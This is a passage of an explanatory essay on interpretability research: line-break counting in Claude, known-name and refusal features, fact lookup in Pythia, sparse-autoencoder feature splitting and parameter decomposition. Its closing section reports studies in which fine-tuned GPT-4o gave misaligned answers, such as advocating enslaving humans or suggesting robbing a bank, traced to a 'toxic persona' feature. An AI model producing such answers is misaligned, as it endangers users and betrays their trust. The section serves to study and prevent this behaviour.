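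The method has its own drawbacks. It uses sparse autoencoders at every layer in place of transcoders, so the steps through the neurons are no longer simple sums. It also explains each token's score separately, although the attention a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 5 gets most of the attention if the others score 1, but very little if one of them scores 10. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the lower-scoring tokens by hand but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

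*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers a second way to investigate why an attention head attends to particular tokens. It splits the space in which queries and keys interact into parts with only a few dimensions each, and attributes attention scores to those parts. In the open models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, it finds parts for categories of meaning and parts that record which items in a text belong together.

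### When to start a new line

A study of line breaks also centres on attention. Much of the text that language models learn from has a fixed width, such as old emails and source code. To continue such text, a model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. The model receives only a list of tokens, without character counts, so it can't see the edge of the page as people can.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word takes ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so Claude starts a new line.

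In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for the position in the current line and features for the width of the previous line together activate features for the distance to the edge. These combine with a feature for saying "aluminum" to activate one that predicts a line break. The graph is a good explanation because no step assumes the ability to break lines, and the position and width counts come from the lengths of the tokens.

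Each of the ten position features is active over a range of character counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider further along the line. The researchers averaged Claude's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a single twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Each feature corresponds to a part of this curve, and the two or three that are active at any moment together indicate the position.

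The curve makes it much easier to see how the model compares the count with the width. In a toy version, each number n sits on a circle at an angle of 2n degrees. To detect that 8 characters remain, a head can rotate the point for the count i by 16 degrees and take its dot product with the point for the width k. The result is cos(2° × (k − i − 8)), which is highest when k − i = 8. The table compares this with multiplying the two numbers, which is roughly all a head could do if the numbers lay on a straight line.

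| Count i | Width k | Characters left | i × k | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1 |
| 72 | 80 | 8 | 5,760 | 1 |
| 42 | 80 | 38 | 3,360 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 500 | 0.44 |

No threshold on the product can separate the first two rows from the third, but the rotation separates them for both widths with the same weights. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the real curves in this way. These heads align each count with a slightly larger width, so they attend to the previous line break when the edge is near.

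On the toy circle, the score falls only from 1 to 0.9994 when 9 characters are left instead of 8, which is too small a difference to rely on. The real curve therefore needs more twists, and extra dimensions let the model keep neighbouring counts further apart. Claude also uses several heads with different offsets. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, as a toy head with its peak at 11 would, but the other heads' outputs distinguish the two.

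To explain how Claude counts, rather than only describe the features as points on a curve, the researchers traced the curve back to attention heads in the first layers. Each of these heads attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a crude estimate of the number of tokens in the line, which the head multiplies by an average length of about four characters and adjusts if the tokens are unusually long or short. For example, a head that switches after 5 tokens contributes an estimate of about 20 characters while it attends only to the line break. The heads switch at different points, and the sum of their estimates is much more accurate than any single one. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. The chain of explanation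 ends at token lengths, which are part of the fixed numbers that represent each token.

Finally, the model compares the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions had a 91% chance of ranking a place that needed a line break above one that didn't.

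### One rotation or a hundred arrows

The graph and the curve describe the same computation. Gurnee and colleagues say that the features capture the character count completely, apart from reconstruction error, and that arrows between features can represent what the heads do to it. Both explanations also trace back to the tokens. But the graph gives a reader more to take in. If there are ten features for the count and, say, ten for the width, the graph has to list 100 pairs for each head, without showing why those pairs have the weights they do. On the curve, one rotation accounts for all 100 pairs. The researchers call the graph's extra burden a complexity tax.

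The longer description is also more local. A graph explains why Claude broke one particular line at one width, and another prompt needs another graph. Someone could collect graphs for every width without noticing that a single rule covers them all. The rule explains how Claude can break lines at any width in the range. After finding one head that rotates the curve, the researchers also used the rule to predict, correctly, that there would have to be others.

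The researchers tested the curve by changing the model's activations. Removing the six dimensions early in the model substantially worsened its predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Claude broke the line before "aluminum".

The account of the counting heads also led the researchers to a mistake in the model that they would never have predicted from the label "line-break feature". On other kinds of text, some of these heads attend to the symbols @@, which programmers' change logs use as a separator. Inserting @@ into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction, which originally had a probability of 79%. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a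 moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction came mostly from code, and they also tended to draw the heads' attention away.

The features are still needed. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaks without them and made no progress, because they were measuring quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They then used the features to work out where to look. Finding the curve still took a lot of manual work, though it helped that researchers know the character count and can vary it at will. For a set of features about refusing requests, for example, it is much less obvious what curve or surface to look for.

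Later work suggests that the curve also occurs in other models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines at a fixed width. The curve appears during an abrupt change in training, when the model's predictions also become accurate. Removing the relevant dimensions has no effect early on but does increasing damage as the curve forms, as we would expect if the model comes to depend on it. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the curve in open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia. Size alone did not determine how well a model handled line breaks. They also found that some automatically written labels failed to describe what the position features do.

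The line-break account is still incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Claude settles on a width when earlier lines differ in length, or what it does when several next words are plausible. They also largely took the choice of word for granted. The curve explains how Claude determines that "aluminum" won't fit, but the only explanation for why Claude was about to write "aluminum" is a feature for saying that word.

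## Known names and stored facts

If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". If the name is Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognise, it apologises and declines to name a sport. Yet without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues note that training on ordinary text rewards such guesses, because the name of a sport usually follows those words. Later training taught the model to decline instead. Researchers have explained the difference between the two chat answers by features for known and unknown names, but this doesn't explain how the network detects that a name is known.

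### Declining by default

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They picked the features that best separated known from unknown names across all four categories. The unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and the known-name feature is active on the correct names.

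The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made refusals slightly rarer, and in one example the model invented facts about a nonexistent player. Preventing every layer from writing in the unknown-name direction also greatly reduced refusals. Part of the effect probably comes from changes in attention. Some later heads copy facts from the name to the end of the question, and steering towards "unknown" made them attend less to the name, even when the name was a known one.

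Lindsey and colleagues traced a more detailed circuit in Claude. Features for the chat format directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be on by default for any name, also activate this group. When the prompt mentions Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate known-name and known-answer features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.

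As a toy version, let k be the strength of the known-name signal and

c = ReLU(1 − 2k)

the strength of "can't answer", and suppose the model declines when c is above 0.5. For Batkin, k is 0 and c is 1, so it declines. For Jordan, k is 1 and c is 0. A half-familiar name with k = 0.4 gives c = 0.2, so the model answers. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model can recall the particular fact that the user asked for.

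This could explain one kind of hallucination. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that Karpathy didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, no known-answer features were active and the model declined without intervention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such hallucinations as a "misfire" of the known-answer circuit.

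On this account, we should expect mistakes about people whose names the model recognises but about whom it stores few facts. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) suggests that these mistakes are harder to detect than those about invented names. A forgotten fact concerns the connection between a person and a property, so it isn't marked by an unusual sequence of tokens as an invented name is.

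### How much do these features carry?

The interventions on Claude only partly supported the proposed circuit. Promoting the known-answer features made the model name a sport for Batkin, such as chess, and suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced replies like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question. Most of the interesting effects required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that their explanation was incomplete.

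Ferrando and colleagues had also used large changes, about twice the size of Gemma's whole activation at that point. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked whether the same features matter at ordinary values. They first reproduced the steering result, with refusals rising from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. When they instead set the unknown-name feature on the name's last token to a value near the top of its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

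In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. Gemma declined to answer 27.7 percentage points more often for the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from an unknown name to its known partner reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3 points. Copying the known-name feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. The test can detect features that matter, since copying a set of 147 features for singular and plural subjects in a small model reproduced 95% of the difference in that model's preference between verb forms.

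Familiarity may be spread over more than one feature. Che and Li fitted a new direction to the difference between known and unknown names in Gemma. Removing it eliminated 61% of the gap in refusals, but installing it reproduced only 27%. These edits also change only one token at one layer, and other parts of the network may compensate. Editing a separate direction for refusing instructions reduced refusals by 5 points when done in one place and by 45 points when done at every layer and token. That could be why blocking the unknown-name direction everywhere had such a large effect in the earlier study.

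A model can also detect that a name is fake without declining to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction that separates fake from real names but pushes the output away from refusal. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model would mostly repeat the start of the name, and removing the direction hardly changed this. So finding a feature for unknown names doesn't show that it causes the refusals. In Gemma, the evidence for a single switch now looks weak. Che and Li didn't test Claude, but the strong interventions needed in Claude are a reason for similar doubt.

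### From two tokens to one person

Even if the switch works as described, something has to turn it on. In Claude, the known-name features get their input from features specific to Michael Jordan. This step explains something, because a feature for one person doesn't distinguish known names from unknown ones in general. But the network then needs a way to recognise each of the many people it knows about. "Michael" and "Jordan" both occur in other names, so the network has to respond to the combination.

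Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to explain this kind of lookup neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding* (2023). They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The prompts covered 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. They chose sports partly because most names reveal little about which sport the person plays.

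Part of the chain was easy to follow. Attention in the first two layers brings the first name to the surname's token. Five layers with about 50,000 neurons in total then turn the combined names into a direction for the sport, and later heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. A stripped-down model containing only this lookup still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. How the five layers work remained unclear.

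They can't just add up evidence from the two names. If the sum is above a threshold for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be above it for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, by the same argument that ruled out a direct route in Claude's arithmetic.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

One hypothesis was that individual neurons combine the names in a single step. A neuron that computes ReLU(michael + jordan − 1), which has the same form as the toy French detector, is active only for the full name. To save space, each neuron would do this for many athletes at once. The Google DeepMind team derived three predictions from this idea, and all of them failed:

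| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The five layers work independently of one another | Cutting the connections between them made the model worse |
| The same neurons supply every fact about a person | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, different neurons mattered for different facts |
| The neurons that pass on the sport do the combining themselves | The typical neuron did only about 23% of it |

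To measure how much a neuron combined the two names, the team took its activation for Michael Jordan, subtracted its averages for other Michaels and other Jordans, and added back its average for people with neither name. A neuron that requires both names scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that adds them up scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. In most of the neurons that passed on the sport, the bulk of this score was already present in their input, so earlier neurons must have done much of the combining.

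According to the other hypothesis, hash and lookup, early layers scramble each full name into a pattern unlike that of any other name, and later layers map the patterns to sports. The scrambling would not depend on the facts stored in the model, so its output should contain no information about the sport, and it should treat known and unknown names alike. Neither prediction held. A simple classifier could read the sport from the activations increasingly well from layer to layer, with no clean break between scrambling and lookup. Known names also produced larger outputs than unknown ones, even in a layer before the five. However, the layers did break up the additive structure of the names, and the team thought a weaker version of the hypothesis might be partly true, though they found it very hard to test.

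The difference in output size may be relevant to refusals. If early layers already respond more strongly to familiar names, later features for known names could detect that difference. The team measured it only to test the hashing idea, so for now it is only a possible explanation.

The researchers did find one neuron with an understandable role. It was more active for baseball players than for others, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its role was to boost a baseball signal that was already there, which is a transmissive step. It still distinguished baseball players fairly well when the researchers removed the obvious sources of that signal from its input. But it was also active on unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links", and it accounted for only part of the lookup.

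After six or seven person-months, Nanda and colleagues essentially gave up on a full account. They recommended treating the early layers as a table that converts a name into a set of facts, and studying how later layers use those facts. They suspected that the lookup might have no further structure that a person could understand.

### A table of 1,585 bits

Calling a fact memorised may be a proper end to the explanation or a way of giving up. A count helps to distinguish the two. Suppose 1,000 athletes each play one of three sports, assigned at random with equal probability. There are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, and identifying one of them takes

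1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits

Only a tiny minority of assignments can have a shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than assignments. Fewer than one assignment in ten million could have a description of 1,560 bits or less. For practically every such table, then, there is no shorter rule to find.

Modular addition is the opposite case. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would take about 87,000 bits if its entries were arbitrary, but a one-line rule generates them. A researcher who stopped at "the network memorised its addition table" would have missed the explanation.

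The Google DeepMind team make a related argument about intermediate features. An image classifier can use edges because edges help with many images. In pure memorisation, nothing that athletes share helps to predict the sport, so general intermediate features don't help the network. Listing a neuron's activations, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, still describes it exactly. But such a list can be made for any network on a finite set of inputs, including the one that adds, so an explanation can satisfactorily end with a list only where there is no shorter rule.

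The count shows that we should stop looking in the network for a reason why Jordan goes with basketball and Brett with baseball, beyond the fact that training stored those pairs. It doesn't show how five layers of neurons store and retrieve them. An easily understood lookup, with one neuron per athlete, could contain exactly the same table. "It is memorised" is therefore a proper place to stop when explaining the table's contents, but the mechanism still needs an explanation.

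The same reasoning applies to storing which names are known. With 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames there are a million combinations, and specifying an arbitrary 1,000 of them takes about 11,400 bits, seven times as many as storing their sports. If the network can tolerate mistaking one unknown name in 100 for a known one, about 6,600 bits are enough. Some false recognition might therefore be worth accepting to save storage, though none of the studies of known-name features tested this.

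Treating the lookup as a table also has a practical drawback, because researchers can check the entries they think of but can't be sure they have found every fact the layers supply. An explanation of this kind would also score badly under the compact-proof standard of Gross and colleagues, though for an arbitrary table a bad score isn't a flaw in the explanation.

### Real facts are not arbitrary

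The obvious objection is that athletes' names and sports are not paired at random. Names hint at where a person comes from, and some surnames belong to only one famous athlete. Facts also constrain one another. If a network has stored that Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls, it doesn't need to store separately that he played basketball.

The better the hints, the fewer bits the table needs. Suppose a name makes one sport 80% likely and each of the other two 10% likely. Each athlete then takes about 0.92 bits on average instead of 1.585, so the table shrinks from 1,585 bits to about 922, plus the bits needed to describe the rule. The rule should be explained in terms of features, but the model still has to memorize the 922 bits.

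Google DeepMind's team accept this and call such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". Their everyday example is English plurals, where adding an s usually works but "child" is an exception. They knew that the athletes' surnames gave some information about the sport, but judged that such hints couldn't account for the model's accuracy. That seems plausible for sports. For facts in general, a researcher needs to measure how much regularities explain before concluding that the model looks up the rest as if from a table.

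Work on weights may help with that measurement. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* changes a model's weights slightly in different directions and measures how the average loss responds. The average hardly moves when the changed weights store one memorised passage, because few examples are affected, but it moves much more when the change affects a mechanism that the model uses on many inputs. If the two can be separated reliably, an experiment can contradict the claim that something is memorised.

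### Building a table that works

Another way to understand the mechanism is to build one. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, contrast this with the usual "forensic" approach of picking apart a trained model. Following up on this work, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, gave a formula for the weights of a layer that stores any chosen list of facts. In simplified form, each stored name votes for its own fact, and its vote is larger the more it resembles the name in the question:

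score for a sport = sum of K(stored name, name in question) over the athletes who play it

where K measures the resemblance. Suppose the layer stores Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with basketball, and George Brett with baseball. If the question is about Jordan, the resemblance might be 1 for Jordan, 0.1 for Duncan and 0.2 for Brett. Basketball then scores 1.1 and baseball 0.2. No neuron has to stand for a particular athlete. As the list grows, the small resemblances add up, until they swamp the right answer and the layer is full.

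Garcia and colleagues proved that the number of facts such a layer can hold grows with its size about as fast as any method allows. The limit comes from the same kind of count as the 1,585 bits. If each weight could hold two bits, the 1,000 arbitrary sports would need at least about 800 weights. They also found that a layer must score the right answer clearly above the others, because the attention heads that pass it a name add noise.

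This is a much better place for the explanation to stop than the word "memorised". The table is as long as it has to be, but a short rule explains how the layer reads it, and no step assumes that the layer can already produce the answer. It is less certain that trained models use the same rule. Garcia and colleagues showed that, under a mild condition, any layer of this type can be rewritten exactly as a sum of votes from examples, even if it has memorised nothing. Rewriting one of Pythia's layers this way would therefore not show that it works as a table.

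They also replaced a layer in a model with one that stored a revised list of facts. The model gave the new answers, and its answers about other facts stayed almost the same, whereas earlier editing methods scored as low as 30% when changing a tenth of the facts. This was a proof of concept using layers made for storing facts. In Pythia, the neurons that look up athletes also contribute to much of the model's other behavior, so replacing them would require knowing what else they store.

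## Features that divide into further features

An explanation of a feature can say what made it active or what it consists of. The first kind traces a chain back through earlier features to the input, as in the work on arithmetic, line breaks and athletes' names. The second kind divides the feature into other features, which may divide further. A feature for Albert Einstein might be a combination of features for scientists, famous people and Germany, and the one for scientists might itself be a combination. The number of layers limits the first kind of chain but not the second, because a feature and its parts can all be directions in the same layer. It is therefore less obvious that the second kind ever reaches a smallest unit.

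### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can hold, and that choice affects which features they find. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites an example involving base64 from earlier work at Anthropic. Base64 is a format that encodes data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, while a larger dictionary had three: one for letters in such text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode ordinary characters.

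Larger dictionaries also contain features that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the result matched the real activations. A feature was new if it improved the match, and duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary if it made the match worse. Comparing dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the language model GPT-2 small, they counted 657 features in the larger one with no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". So part of a small dictionary's remainder consists of whole features that it lacks.

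Feature absorption is a related effect that makes labels less reliable. EleutherAI describes it as a feature gaining an "implicit" meaning in addition to its explicit one. Suppose an autoencoder's dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time. If the direction for "short" includes the direction for "starts with S", the autoencoder can represent the word with one active feature instead of two. The "starts with S" feature then stays off on "short", although it is active on "shirt" and "sand". Someone tracing how the model identifies the first letter of "short" would find an apparent gap in the causal chain, because the "short" feature contains that information.

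EleutherAI points out that different absorptions can work about equally well, so two autoencoders can learn different features. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, trained from different random starting values, shared only 30% of their features.

### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the features in a large dictionary are basic units. They trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first autoencoder's dictionary. The meta-SAE breaks each direction into a few parts, just as the first autoencoder breaks activations into features. The first dictionary had 49,152 features from one layer of GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE's dictionary had 2,304 parts, and it used about four on average for each feature.

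The Einstein feature broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The last part may be an example of absorption. A feature for rugby had parts for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R.

None of these parts detects Einstein, so the analysis isn't circular. But it only covers what the feature represents once it is active. Max Planck was also a famous German physicist, and the list of parts doesn't explain why a text about Planck would leave the Einstein feature off. Explaining that requires tracing the causal chain back to the tokens.

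The parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the first dictionary's directions. The rest of the Einstein direction might represent something unique to Einstein, or it might divide further. To check what the parts meant, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it which of five features they belonged to. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The four wrong options were random, so one informative part would often be enough to identify the feature, and GPT-4o-mini had written the descriptions after seeing the features that contained the parts.

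Interventions are a better test of whether the model uses the parts. In earlier experiments, the same team replaced GPT-2's Tokyo feature with its Paris feature in sentences about Tokyo, and the model then preferred France, French, Europe and the euro. When they exchanged only some of the parts, it preferred French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia. This suggests that the parts allow finer control than the whole feature. However, the team found this edit by trying every combination, and one of the parts they removed was labelled as referring to Japan, so someone relying on the labels alone would not have predicted the result.

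A third autoencoder could decompose the parts further. The parts already resembled the features in an ordinary 3,072-feature dictionary, so decomposing a large dictionary's features mostly led back to those of a smaller one. This process is guaranteed to end, because the layer has 768 activations and any direction is an exact sum of components along those axes. But a single axis usually has no clear meaning, so decomposing that far would lose the explanation.

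### Six features or nine

Why do large dictionaries contain so many combinations? Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* has a simple example. Imagine a model that represents coloured shapes by a colour (red, blue or green) and a shape (circle, triangle or square). Six features are enough to describe what it represents, but an autoencoder with more room might learn nine, one for each combination. The two dictionaries have different strengths:

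| | Separate colours and shapes | One feature per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Features active on a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Connections needed to detect anything blue | 1 | 3 |
| Features needed for 10 colours and 10 shapes | 20 | 100 |

Training favours the second column because it penalises having many active features. A common penalty is the sum of the features' strengths. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, the penalty for a blue square is 2. A single direction halfway between them reaches the same point with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly, so the lower penalty leads the autoencoder to learn the combination, even though the imagined model treats colour and shape separately.

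In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tried this with a tiny network and two pairs of features. Their autoencoders learned the combinations. But in the first experiment, a feature from one pair always appeared with one from the other, at equal strength. After a reader's criticism, Anders conceded that the combinations were the real features of that dataset. When features appeared alone 75% of the time, more of the autoencoders found the separate features, though not reliably. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but is little evidence of how often it occurs in language models.

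Another reader thought learning the combinations was a success. Anders replied that it counts as a failure only if one assumes that autoencoders should recover the underlying features.

### Useful units that are not basic

Real concepts rarely divide as neatly as colours and shapes. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether a network should represent greyhounds with a separate feature or a variation on the dog feature. A dictionary with no size limit could contain one feature for every training example. Smith compares this to the scheme of a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who gives every number its own name, which is the opposite of a number system.

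We can often understand a feature without understanding its parts. If understanding a feature always required understanding its parts, the lack of smallest units would make the regress vicious. The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude explains the last digit of a sum because researchers know when it is active and what it does next. Dividing it into smaller features might be interesting, but the explanation doesn't depend on it. For the same reason, a neurobiologist can end an explanation at ions without explaining what ions are made of.

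This is roughly how defenders of sparse autoencoders reply. Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size yields a unique and complete set of indivisible features, but they still think the autoencoders can be useful and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Smith came to a similar view.

The reply seems right for explanations of particular behaviours, but it doesn't make the choice of units arbitrary. Suppose the imagined model's training data contained no green triangles. The dictionary with separate colours and shapes can still describe one, while the other dictionary needs a new entry. An intervention could also support one set of units. If replacing the blue direction with the green one changes the model's answer for every shape, that is good evidence that the model represents colour separately.

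The reply also doesn't help the plan that Smith criticised, which was to check every feature of a model for danger. Anthropic believed that even its dictionary of 34 million features was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that nobody had said precisely what a complete set would be. They also had trouble telling similar features apart in Llama 3.1. If the list of features changes with the size of the dictionary, finding nothing dangerous in one dictionary gives little evidence about what a larger one might contain.

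### Splitting the weights

Some researchers have looked for better units in the weights. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are poor candidates because they don't match the network's own divisions. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

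The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made every piece as large as the whole network, which used a great deal of memory. It also needed a good guess in advance of how many pieces an input would use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these with much smaller pieces. Each one belongs to a single weight matrix, reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another:

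W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here W is the matrix, each v is the direction that a piece reads, and each u is the direction it writes. A piece counts as unimportant on an input if removing it, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. A second network learns to predict which pieces are unimportant, and training removes those pieces by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks that Bushnaq and colleagues tried.

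The random removals are meant to prevent splitting. Suppose a network doubles a number using a single weight of 2. A bad decomposition could have one piece of 2 for prose, another piece of 2 for code, and a leftover of −2, which add up to 2. On code, switching off the prose piece and the leftover gives the right weight. But if both were unimportant, it should also be safe to leave either one on. If the prose piece stays on with the code piece, the weight is 4, and if the leftover stays on instead, the weight is 0. This decomposition therefore fails the test, while a single piece of 2 for both kinds of text passes.

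*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a language model with 67 million parameters. Training uses random removals and also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The researchers then varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they had room for.

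This is good evidence that the method avoids the splitting seen in autoencoders, at least in small models. It doesn't prove that the pieces are the smallest units, because the pieces could differ between runs even if their number stays the same, and the result depends on what counts as a simple piece. Some pieces in early runs did two unrelated jobs, so the researchers added a penalty to separate them. They acknowledge that they have no general measure of a piece's simplicity.

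The stricter test also showed that some explanations only looked complete. In one example, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">" after "< u , v". A graph of only 14 pieces predicted the bracket correctly with everything else switched off, but failed completely when the search could switch other pieces back on. The graph that passed the stricter test was far more intricate, and showed attention carrying information from the opening bracket to the later token over several layers. Removing one layer's attention pieces from the original model cut the bracket's probability to 0.015, but under the easier test, removing them from the larger graph made almost no difference.

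These explanations leave out much of the model's computation. When unimportant pieces were removed by random amounts, the decomposed model predicted text only as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When only the important pieces were kept, it did only as well as the original had after about 10%. A long enough search could also find removals of supposedly unimportant pieces that wrecked the output. The leftover here consists of known weights, unlike an error node in an attribution graph, but knowing the weights doesn't explain what they do.

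In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant said that the method would also struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a different risk when researchers use very few examples, such as one sentence about Kobe Bryant and one about Tiger Woods. Processing these examples takes only a small part of GPT-2, so training can write a new, simpler computation into the unused pieces. Researchers would then be explaining something that GPT-2 doesn't do.

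*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied the method to larger models, training decompositions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that an arrow in their own graphs shows how strongly one piece influences another but not what function connects them, a limit that larger models don't remove. They therefore describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete.

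## Persona features and emergent misalignment

Most of the explanations so far concern networks whose weights stay the same. Training causes emergent misalignment, so an explanation of it also has to cover the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that advocated enslaving humans.

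The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

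### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

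To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. They then took four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature's average activity rises after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad answers.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rise most and add each one's direction to the original model's activations.
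3. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Read the texts on which these ten are most active.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". A persona here is a character with consistent traits that the model can write as. Steering the original model towards this feature made it answer like a comic villain, for example by wishing for control over everyone's lives. Steering fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

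Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report results for four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In Gemma 3 27B, steering towards a similar feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In a misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a feature for the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment.

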